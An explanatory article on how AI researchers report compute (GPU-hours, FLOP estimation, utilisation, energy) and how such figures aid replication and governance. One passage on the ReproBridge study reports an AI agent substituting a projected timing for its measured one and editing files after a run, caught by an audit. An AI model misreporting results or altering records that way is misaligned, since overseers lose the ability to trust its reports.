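# Reporting the compute used in AI experiments: what to disclose, and what it does for replication and governance

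## What does it mean to report the compute behind an AI experiment?

In AI research, compute means the calculation an experiment takes and the hardware time it uses. Authors report it by stating what machines they used, for how long, and the total amount of calculation, ideally including runs left out of the paper. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across the brain over time. Researchers train a foundation model on a broad body of data and then adapt it to many tasks. The team trained a family of models on brain scans from more than 200 source datasets to find out how much the results improved with more scans, with larger models and with longer training. They report in the appendix that the experiments took about 10,347 GPU-hours.

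A GPU-hour is one graphics chip reserved for one hour, so the study would have occupied a single chip for about 431 days, or eight chips for 54. Another lab can judge from that total alone whether it could attempt the same study. The appendix also reports that training took 9,464 GPU-hours and testing the trained models took 883. About 94% of the hours were on NVIDIA's A800 chip with 80 GB of memory, and the rest were on the A100. The largest training set, 63,401 recordings, accounts for 46% of the total, more than three times the share of any other size. A lab without enough compute for the full study could therefore leave out the largest set and save nearly half the GPU-hours.

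### The units

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images, which means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network is mostly work of that kind. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program with one set of settings. GPU-hours measure how long GPUs are reserved, added up across chips and runs, so a run that reserves eight GPUs for three hours uses 24 GPU-hours. They don't measure how much work the chips do. A chip that spends half the hour waiting for data still counts as a full GPU-hour, and a new chip usually does more calculation in an hour than an old one.

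Researchers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that Ye and colleagues use the EFLOP, which is 10^18 operations. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip works, so it differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. A chip that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. Real programs reach only part of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilisation, and any conversion between hours and FLOP depends on it. Because writers often confuse the two abbreviations, *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) uses "FPO" instead of "FLOPs".

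GPU-hours and FLOP counts cannot replace each other. Ye and colleagues use GPU-hours to document what the study consumed and EFLOP to compare models, because a FLOP count does not depend on which chip ran the computation. But a FLOP count does not measure memory use, as Schwartz and colleagues concede, and a lab cannot run a model that does not fit in its chips' memory, however few operations the model needs.

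Compute can also be divided into training and inference. In training, a program feeds examples through a model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. Inference means running the model with its parameters fixed. Training uses more compute per example because working out the adjustments requires a backward pass through the model, which Ye and colleagues estimate takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training also goes through the examples repeatedly. The larger of the two models they finally selected had gone through its 63,401 recordings the equivalent of 291 times.

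Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) give compute figures for both training and inference in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their models propose good values for hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. Training the models took an estimated 1,872 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. The largest model needs about half a second on one H100 to make a proposal, so inference would use more GPU time than training only after some 13 million proposals. Building the dataset also took about 50,595 hours on CPUs (general-purpose processors), and a report covering only GPUs would have omitted that time.

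### One run, the reported runs, the whole project

People who refer to "the compute" of a paper may mean the compute used for one run, for all the runs in the paper, or for the whole project, including abandoned attempts.

Ye and colleagues estimate compute for single runs, putting their two selected models at 0.128 and 1.97 EFLOP. The smaller model is a copy saved 16% of the way through its planned training schedule, and the full schedule would take about 0.8 EFLOP. So the compute behind a model and the compute of the run that produced it can differ sixfold.

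The runs in their main analysis, which covers six sizes of training set, took 10,178 GPU-hours. The headline figure of 10,347 adds 169 hours for experiments outside that analysis. It comes closest to the compute used by the whole project, but the breakdown has no line for pilot or crashed runs, and a reader cannot tell whether the additional hours include them. It would be very unusual for such runs to take under 2% of a project's compute, so the total is safest read as a minimum.

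The compute used for tuning is also easy to miss. For every combination of model size and amount of data, Klein and colleagues tried three learning rates (how large each adjustment to the parameters is) and three batch sizes (how many examples go into each adjustment), then kept the best of the nine settings. A reader who looks only at the curve for the best setting sees one of the nine runs. Their 1,872 GPU-hours cover "all models in our grid", which probably includes all nine, though the phrase could also mean only the best ones.

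Such gaps are common. In a survey of authors by Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, 65 of 140 papers had used more GPUs than they stated, possibly for experiments that the authors left out. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now has authors address all three amounts in a checklist, but they can comply loosely. The checklist answer in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, gives one H100 and a total in the "tens of GPU-hours", and does not mention whether the project needed more.

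### Reproduction and replication

Reporting compute is useful largely because it helps other people check a result. They can reproduce it, which means obtaining the same result with the original code and data, or replicate it, which means obtaining a consistent result with independently written code or new data.

The terminology varies between fields. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), replication requires each study to collect its own data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) instead requires another team to write its own code, using either the same data or different data. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, used "reproducibility" and "replication" the other way round until 2020, when its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* swapped them to match the rest of science. In an older computing paper,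 "replication" may therefore mean only rerunning the original program.

Reproducing a result and replicating it call for different compute figures. To reproduce a result, a team needs to know which chip the program ran on, how much memory it used and how long it took. A replicating team has new code and must search for the best settings, so it helps to know how many settings the original team tried. That number can't be worked out from the compute used in the final run.

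### Who reads a compute statement

A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment uses the compute statement to see what resources they will need. A reviewer uses it to judge whether the paper's comparison was fair. Suppose the authors tuned their own method over a hundred settings and the rival method over five. Their method may win because it is better or because it was tuned more, and a reviewer needs the tuning budgets to judge which.

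Funders want the total compute, including failed runs, because those runs drew on the same allocation. This matters in practice for academic groups such as Klein and colleagues, who thank a computing centre at TU Dresden that the German federal and state governments jointly support, along with other publicly funded clusters. A body that allocates machine time needs to know how much a project of this type uses, including CPU-hours.

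Laws that attach duties to models above a certain size usually measure size by the compute used to train the model, in FLOP, so a total in GPU-hours must be converted first. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, asks for a similar figure. Its guidance, reprinted in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), calls for the compute of the final training run across all stages, to one significant figure, and gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP as an example. That is about 25 million times the compute behind the larger of the two brain-scan models. One significant figure is enough to place most models above or below a legal threshold, but it is of little use to anyone planning to repeat the work. It also leaves out the failed attempts that a funder paid for, because it covers only the final run.

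### How the practice began

The argument for compute statements took shape in 2018 and 2019. In *Green AI*, published in July 2019, Schwartz and colleagues complained that AI research rewarded accuracy without disclosing the compute behind it. They expressed the compute needed for a result as Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H, where E is the compute needed to process one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of tuning experiments. They noted that papers often underreported H, which could be very large. One Google project had trained more than 12,800 networks in search of a good design. Two months later, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with *Green AI*, showed that an unstated H can change the conclusion. They tuned two text classifiers with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected accuracy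 with fewer than about ten attempts, but a neural network overtook it with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, would take about 18 GPU-days of random tuning. The original BiDAF paper did not report its tuning compute, and its developers may have used less, since experienced people can tune by hand. Of 50 papers drawn at random from a 2018 conference on language processing, 18% described the computing infrastructure, 14% gave a running time and 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

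Conferences were introducing checklists over the same period. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe the one that NeurIPS tried out on its 2018 papers and made compulsory for 2019. It asked for a description of the computing infrastructure and the exact number of evaluation runs, but not for total compute or for runs left out of the paper. Pineau and colleagues reported that 34% of reviewers found the answers useful, but had no conclusive evidence that papers improved. The language-processing conferences adopted their own checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied 10,405 responses to it and found that authors reported more about efficiency after its introduction, though this does not show that the checklist caused the increase. Reporting is still incomplete. *More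 Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 language-processing papers, of which 49.6% name a recognisable GPU model and only 38.5% also state how many GPUs were used.

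## What should a compute statement contain, and how are the numbers worked out?

In a full compute statement, authors name the chip and its memory, the number of chips, the numerical precision, and the cluster or cloud provider. They give the time per run, the number of runs, and the total compute, and they report development compute separately. If the project paid for calls to another company's model, they list those too. Most of this information comes straight from job logs, and only the total in FLOP takes much calculation.

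### What each item is for

A compute statement needs to name the exact chip model, because converting hours into FLOP requires the chip's peak speed. For example, NVIDIA sells the H100 as a module for special server boards (SXM) and as a card for ordinary servers (PCIe), and the card's peak speed is about a quarter lower.

A total in GPU-hours doesn't show how many chips were used. A run of 59,000 GPU-hours could take 64 chips 38 days or 1,024 chips a little over two days. Using 1,024 chips requires a fast network and software that splits the work across many servers, so a lab without them would have to plan for the longer run.

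A compute statement should give the memory of each chip, because memory determines whether the program can start. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 16-bit weights and 32-bit optimiser states, which are running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. A common version of that set-up takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB before it processes any text, which is more than one 80 GB chip can hold. Ye and colleagues give the memory size of their A800 chips but not of the A100s used for the other 667 hours, and NVIDIA sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 GB.

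Numerical precision is the number of bits a program uses for each number, and chips calculate faster with fewer bits. The H100 SXM peaks at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and at about twice that in 8-bit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, assumes the most likely precision when it cannot find the real one. If it confuses 8-bit with 16-bit, its estimate is wrong by a factor of about two.

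Knowing the cluster or cloud provider can help readers infer the network, the price and the source of electricity. He et al. measured costs on two clusters, one with H100s and one with A100s, but did not name either cluster.

The time per run and the number of runs matter because the same total could describe ten long runs or a thousand short ones. A small lab could learn something by repeating a hundred of the short runs, but might not manage even one of the long ones. Klein and colleagues report 1,872 GPU-hours for models from 2 million to 80 million parameters, and a reader can't work out from that total alone how much compute the largest model needs.

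The total should include CPU time if the experiments used much of it. Development compute should be listed separately, since anyone doing similar work will also need compute for pilots and failed runs.

Many projects also pay to use another company's model, for example to write training examples or grade answers. Authors usually can't give GPU-hours for this use, because providers rarely publish the compute behind it. The best substitute is to report the model's name and version, the dates of use, the price, and the number of tokens sent and received. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. A price alone soon becomes hard to interpret, because providers change their rates and withdraw models.

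### Counting the operations

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes how to estimate FLOP either from the model's design and the amount of data or from the hardware and the training time.

The first starts with the operations each parameter requires. In a dense language model, every parameter is used to process every token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition each time, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Many chips do both operations in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its database, counts that step as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers state chip speeds. An author who counts it as one will report half the usual figure.

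Training adds the backward pass, which involves two calculations at each layer. The program works out how the error depends on the layer's parameters, in order to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's input, in order to pass the error back to the layer before. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts each of these at about the cost of a forward pass. Training therefore takes three times the compute of a forward pass, or 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

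training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The token count has to include repeats, so an author counts text four times if the model trained on it four times.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute without the amount of data. Ye and colleagues reconstructed the training compute of six earlier brain-scan models. Brain-Semantoks, with 129 million parameters, took 0.18 EFLOP. The larger version of BrainLM, with 111 million parameters, took 207 EFLOP, more than a thousand times as much. For BrainLM, they used a FLOP counter that its developers had published. For most of the others, they multiplied the compute for one example by the number of examples processed, and they trusted the files saved with a trained model over the description in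 its paper.

### Multiplying out the hardware time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The number of chips and the seconds come from the job log, and the peak comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. NVIDIA's headline 16-bit figure for the H100, 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, assumes that half the numbers in certain matrices are zero and that the chip skips them. Ordinary training does not work that way, so the right figure is the 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s given above.

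Utilisation is the hardest figure to estimate. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but were uncertain which rate was best. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also treats 30% as a reasonable baseline. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training models on university budgets, first calculated training times from peak speeds alone, which amounts to assuming 100% utilisation. Because that ignores delays such as waiting for memory, it then timed real runs.

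At 40% utilisation, an H100 sustains 0.4 × 989 × 10^12, or about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP by that speed gives 212 million GPU-seconds, or about 59,000 GPU-hours. The table shows how utilisation affects the GPU-hours calculated from a known FLOP count, and then the FLOP count calculated from known GPU-hours.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | FLOP in 59,000 GPU-hours |
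|---|---|---|
| 20% | 118,000 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| 30% | 79,000 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 40% | 59,000 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| 50% | 47,000 | 1.05 × 10^23 |

An author who has both the logged hours and the operation count can calculate the utilisation rate instead of assuming one, by dividing the counted FLOP by the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed in those hours. The result can also reveal errors. A rate of 110% means there is a mistake, and a rate of 5% needs an explanation.

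The difference can matter legally. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, estimates must be accurate to within 30%. A developer who assumed 40% utilization when the chips achieved 30% would overstate the compute by a third, which is outside that margin.

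### Where the formulas fail

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to only a few of many blocks of parameters, so the formula should use the number of parameters active for each token. If 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters are active, using the full count would overstate the compute tenfold. Authors should report both numbers, because the full count determines how much memory the model needs.

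Recomputation has the opposite effect. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Doing this throughout the model adds a second forward pass and raises the count from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The chips in the worked example would then perform 1.12 × 10^23 operations, a third more than the formula gives. Some authors include the repeated work when they calculate utilisation and others leave it out, so a compute statement needs to specify whether it is included.

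Lower precision raises the hardware's peak speed without changing the number of operations. If the example ran at 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak, it would take about 29,500 GPU-hours, and a reader who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would convert those hours into half the true FLOP. Programs often use 8-bit arithmetic in some steps and 16-bit in others, so no single peak is correct and counting operations is safer.

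The 6 × parameters × tokens rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in the text. Attention takes more computation when the model processes longer text at once. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model that processes 4,096 tokens at a time, it adds at most 15%, and authors commonly ignore it. In very small models, it can account for most of the computation. Klein and colleagues use the rule to compare their models, which also process 4,096 tokens at a time. Judging by the layer sizes they publish, attention in the 2-million-parameter model takes roughly 7 to 15 times as much computation as the rule counts, depending on whether the software skips comparisons that the model is not allowed to use.

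The hardware method does no better on these models. The grid has five model sizes and five token budgets, with nine settings for each combination. The rule puts all of it at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Converting the 1,872 H100-hours at 40% utilisation gives 2.7 × 10^21, almost 90 times as much. Including attention raises the operation count to between 1.2 and 2.2 × 10^20, which still implies that the chips ran at only 2% or 3% of their peak. That is plausible, because such small models don't give an H100 enough arithmetic to do at once. (If the hours cover only the best setting for each combination, the real utilisation was lower still.)

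The same case shows why a FLOP count cannot replace GPU-hours. A lab that used the FLOP count to plan a repeat of the grid, assuming 40% utilisation, would book about 22 GPU-hours but need 1,872. Making the code faster would reduce the GPU-hours without changing the FLOP count.

### Reinforcement learning

Both methods are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and only the training step takes 6.

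He and colleagues publish token counts that let readers separate the compute used to generate attempts from the compute used for training. In one of their runs, an 8-billion-parameter model processed 5.38 billion tokens while producing attempts and 3.31 billion in the training steps. That comes to about 0.9 × 10^20 FLOP for the attempts and 1.6 × 10^20 for the training. An author who applied the usual rule to the training tokens alone would miss about a third of the total. Even the sum is a little low, because the method also runs a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Some of their other runs used an algorithm called PPO, which roughly doubles the training compute because it also trains a second model of equal size, called a critic, to predict the scores.

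Time is harder to predict than FLOP here because the chips may have to wait for other programs. On software-engineering tasks, the average attempt took 18 steps, each call to the environment took 6.3 seconds, and checking the result took 41 seconds. At one call per step, the model is idle on that task for over two and a half minutes per attempt. The system can run other attempts during some of that time, but He and colleagues still measured 38% utilisation on these tasks, against 61% on mathematics problems, where the waits were much shorter. They also recorded 19% of the software attempts as failed, which adds machine time but no useful training data.

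### An itemised disclosure

The October 2026 study by He and colleagues is about how to divide a budget for training agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The researchers varied the number of tasks, the number of environments the agent works in and the number of attempts, and measured which helped most. Their compute disclosure is among the more detailed in academic papers.

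| Part of the project | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main experiments on tasks, environments and attempts | 32,000 |
| Experiments on synthetic training data | 10,000 |
| Testing how to divide the budget, with a final check on a larger model | 5,000 |
| Failed runs, hyperparameter calibration and pilots | 1,000 |
| Experiments added in a later version | 13,000 |
| **Total as stated** | **61,000** |
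| Generating synthetic tasks and environments | 3,500 |

They list the last row separately from the headline figure of 61,000 GPU-hours, along with about $2,800 for calls to closed models. Including that row brings the project's machine time to about 64,500 GPU-hours.

With this split, a lab that accepted the main results and wanted to test only the advice on dividing a budget could plan for around 5,000 GPU-hours. Other lines are less informative. The 13,000 hours for added experiments, a fifth of the total, cover about ten kinds of experiment, but the statement doesn't divide the hours among them or give a separate figure for failures. It also gives no model names or token counts for the $2,800. It is unclear what the money bought, since the team's main comparison of synthetic-data methods replaced each method's original generator with the same open model.

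The 1,000 hours for failures and pilots are only 2% of the original 48,000. He and colleagues fixed their hyperparameters once and reused them everywhere, which would have kept the compute used for tuning low. Even so, 2% is low for a project with hundreds of reinforcement learning runs, and the round number looks like an estimate made afterwards.

Converting the stated total at an assumed 40% utilisation gives 61,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is close to the worked example of a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The uncertainty is large. Even at full speed throughout, the chips could have done only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. He and colleagues equate one run of a 4-billion-parameter model with 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP and about 5 H100-hours, which implies 13% utilisation and would put the project at only 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The 13% is hard to reconcile with the 61%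 they measured on the same kind of task, unless the 61% is the share of time the chips were busy rather than the share of peak speed they reached.

The low estimate is probably wrong, because it conflicts with the token counts. The 8-billion-parameter run described above needs at least 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and a 4-billion-parameter run on the same number of tokens would need half that, or 50 times the stated 2.4 × 10^18. The larger run would take one H100 almost 70 hours at full speed, yet He and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 20 GPU-hours for each point in these experiments. The hours in the itemised list don't fit that range either. The main experiments are described as 18 settings, six data sizes and three repeats, which makes 324 runs averaging 99 GPU-hours. If each setting needed a separate series for tasks, environments and attempts, there were 972 runs averaging 33 GPU-hours.

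So 9 × 10^22 is a reasonable central figure, but the true value could be anywhere from about a third of that to about twice as much. If He and colleagues had published only the total, readers could not have seen these conflicts or questioned the figure.

### From GPU-hours to energy

GPU-hours are a better basis for estimating energy use than FLOP, because a chip draws power even while it waits. Energy use is roughly the GPU-hours times the average power per chip, plus a share for the rest of the server, all multiplied by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (the ratio of the building's total electricity use to that of its computers). An H100 SXM draws up to 700 watts, so the 59,000 GPU-hours in the worked example come to at most 41 megawatt-hours (MWh) for the chips. If the rest of the server uses half as much again and the power usage effectiveness is 1.2, the total is about 74 MWh.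 Chips often run below their maximum power, so readings from their built-in sensors are better than the rated figure. Carbon emissions also depend on the local grid, which is another reason to report where the machines were.

### A statement to copy

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish these figures routinely and points them to an online calculator. The statement below takes its final-run figures from the worked example. The other figures are invented, and capitals mark names for the author to fill in.

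> We trained on 256 NVIDIA H100 SXM GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, on CLUSTER in COUNTRY, using 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit optimiser states. The final run took 230 hours, or 59,000 GPU-hours. It trained a model with 7 × 10^9 parameters, all of them active, on 2 × 10^12 tokens. We estimate 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens, leaving out attention and recomputation), which implies 40% utilisation. The 12 other runs in this paper took between 500 and 1,100 GPU-hours each and 9,000 in total. Pilots, tuning and failed runs took another 21,000, so the whole project used 89,000 GPU-hours. Preparing the data took 40,000 CPU-core-hours. Between March and May 2026 we sent 310 million tokens to MODEL AND VERSION and received 45 million, which cost $1,600. We estimate that the GPU work used 112 MWh of electricity, assuming 1.26 kW per GPU including the server and cooling.

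## How does compute information help others repeat a result?

A lab can use a reported compute total to judge roughly whether it could repeat an experiment, but the GPU time it would need depends on its own hardware and software. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. In a survey for *$100K or 100 Days*, 50 academic researchers typically had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks at best, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Few could get 64 GPUs, but 192 GPU-days could also mean four GPUs for 48 days. *$100K or 100 Days* timed short stretches of training on four A100s and projected that the full run would take only 18 days with the original hyperparameters, because of current hardware and faster software. An old total may therefore overstate the GPU time a repeat would need now.

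Some authors estimate the cost of repeating their experiments. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of how diverse opinions are when language models simulate people, cost about $600 in calls to commercial models. The appendix gives an estimate of $0.10 to $5 and 5 to 40 minutes for repeating one condition with one model, so a reader who doubts a single result can check it cheaply.

### Moving a run to other hardware

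The number of chips often determines the batch size, which affects how a model learns. If each of 64 chips has room for 16 examples, the batch is 1,024. A lab with four such chips can fit only 64 examples at a time, but it can keep the original batch size through gradient accumulation, which means processing 16 groups of 64, adding up the adjustments and applying them all at once. The run takes longer, and the lab has to know the original batch size. If a paper gives only the batch size per chip and leaves out the number of chips, the lab has to guess the total.

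Software can partly make up for a lack of GPU memory. *$100K or 100 Days* tried 20 pairings of Pythia models and GPU types, each with at least two GPUs. Nine of the pairings could not run with default settings, but all 20 ran once the researchers used memory-saving methods, such as dividing the model's data among the GPUs or keeping part of it in the server's ordinary memory. No single GPU, not even an H100, could train the 6.9-billion-parameter model with any of these methods.

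Repeating a result can also depend on parts of the machine other than the GPU. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to repeat the experiments in published papers on servers that pair an NVIDIA GPU with an Arm processor. One agent failed to install the software for eight papers whose authors had released everything, and in five of those cases a package had no ready-made version for Arm. A compute statement that named only the GPU would not have revealed this incompatibility.

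### Comparing run times

If a paper reports that a run took 20 hours and a repeat on the same chips is on track to take 80, the replicator can stop after an hour and look for the cause. The program may be using the wrong numerical precision, or data may be loading too slowly to keep the chips busy. A run that finishes far too early is just as suspicious, since it may have read only part of the dataset.

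A run can be slow and still be correct. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would have taken 41 days with default settings instead of 18 with faster settings that left the training recipe unchanged. Across the tests in *$100K or 100 Days*, the best configuration was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median and 4.7 times as fast as the worst. The study's estimates based on peak speeds were too optimistic by a factor of six compared with the default settings.

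Run times are an imprecise check when the hardware differs. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) also had agents repeat published experiments. In one experiment, the result to reproduce was the time taken by one pass through the data. An agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its projection for the full dataset. Both figures fell within the range that counted as a match. An auditing program detected the substitution from the execution records, which showed that the agent had edited the files after the run ended.

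Many faults leave the run time unchanged. In another paper that Wang and colleagues tested, the released code silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent using the code measured a loss (an error score, where lower is better) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With the labels corrected, the loss was 2.288. The faulty program processed as many images as the correct one, so its run time would probably have looked normal.

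### When different hardware gives a different answer

The same program can produce different results on different chips. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the same questions on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32 questions processed together). They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each model should in theory give the same answers on every set-up.

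One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, running in a 16-bit number format called BF16, was tested on AIME'24, a 30-question mathematics test. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Yuan and colleagues summarise this as "up to 9% variation", which understates the spread. For 12 scores on a 30-question test to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst must be at least six questions, or 20 percentage points, apart.

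The cause is rounding. BF16 keeps so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 0.0016 and 1, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the number of chips and the batch size.

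These errors matter when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model chose "know" in one answer, with a probability of 49.75%. In another answer to the same question, it chose "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write long answers, up to 32,768 tokens in this study. The two non-reasoning models had standard deviations below two points on the same test.

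With 32-bit numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME'24 did not vary. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues also propose a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Test size also matters. On MATH500, a much larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's scores in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one point.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) independently found a hardware effect, though their evidence is weaker. They ran the same models on five computing clusters, and the AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. They let the models choose tokens partly at random and averaged the scores over several random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Scores for these models vary from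 seed to seed with a standard deviation of roughly six points. If each cluster's score averages ten seeds, as in most of their AIME'24 tests, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by four or five points through chance alone, which is only slightly less than the 6-point gap.

Other kinds of result are more robust. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports small numerical differences between three generations of consumer GPU, but its conclusions, which rest on relative comparisons, did not change. Hardware is most likely to matter when a paper claims a gain of a few points on a small test. A replicator who gets a different score in that case needs to know the original chip, chip count, batch size and precision to judge whether rounding could explain the gap.

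Authors who use a commercial model through an API can't supply all of this. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, providers process many users' requests together, which can change the order in which numbers are added, and so the output. Software can make the outputs identical regardless of the batch, but only the provider can install it.

### Do papers that state their compute replicate more often?

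Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tested this directly by trying to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them, or 64%, where success generally meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. Raff then compared the successes and failures on 26 features.

In Raff's study, papers that specified their compute were not significantly more likely to be reproduced (p = 0.257). But a paper counted as specifying its compute even if it gave only a GPU model or a processor's clock speed, and Raff did not count anything in an appendix. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a full statement with run times, memory and development compute would help.

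The amount of compute a paper needed was a significant predictor of whether Raff could reproduce it. Raff had access to a computer cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that required one. Raff suggests that the software for clusters may have been immature, or that the papers may have left out details such as how the machines were connected and how jobs were scheduled. If the second explanation is right, a better compute statement could have helped.

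The strongest predictor of whether Raff could reproduce a paper was readability, measured by how many times he had to read it before finishing the program. He also succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters. He contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply, but only one of the other 24. These are correlations from one person's attempts, and someone with other skills might have struggled with different papers.

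Many researchers would object that code and data matter more than a compute statement. The usual evidence is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a 2024 study by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues. They selected 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not obtain, and spent up to 40 working hours on each of the rest. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data.

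Those percentages stand for six of seven studies and five of 15. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies the same two rates to papers from 2014 to 2024, so its estimates of reproducibility over that decade also depend on these 22 attempts. (Raff found no significant link between releasing code and success, but this does not contradict Gundersen and colleagues, because Raff deliberately avoided the code.)

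Gundersen and colleagues may also have understated the role of compute. When a study needed more hardware than they had, they stopped and recorded the full 40 hours as spent. They list lack of time as a cause for 12 of the 22 studies, but the published results don't show how many of those they stopped for lack of hardware.

Even so, the objection is probably right that the code matters more than the compute statement, because a lab can measure run time and memory by running the code but would have to write the program itself if it had only the statement. The statement is useful earlier, when a lab is deciding whether to attempt the replication.

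### AI agents on a compute budget

In 2026 several groups tested whether AI agents could repeat a published paper's results when given the paper and limited compute. Wang and colleagues used papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and Salunkhe and colleagues used papers from NeurIPS 2025. The largest effort was *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a public challenge from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Volunteers directed the agents, and Abid describes the results in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

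| Study | Papers | Compute available | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | Eight H100s for up to 24 hours per paper | 68% to 89% of measurements with the released code, depending on the agent; 91% to 95% with repaired code and instructions |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 100 | A fixed budget for each paper, up to 96 H100-hours | Best agent: 41% of papers with code, data and model weights; 27% without weights; 15% without code |
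| Abid | 2,226 | $20 of GPU credit for each of the first 750 participants | 12% of papers in full; 51% with at least one verified claim |

The success rates are not comparable because Wang and colleagues tested their agents only on measurements that people had already matched. They started with 1,463 measurements and had five people attempt each one. About 70% agreed with the published value, 12.5% ran but disagreed, and missing files, software conflicts or faulty code blocked 12.7%. Limits on compute or access stopped only 4.4%, but this understates how often compute is an obstacle, since Wang and colleagues had already dropped four of their 50 sampled papers for needing too much of it.

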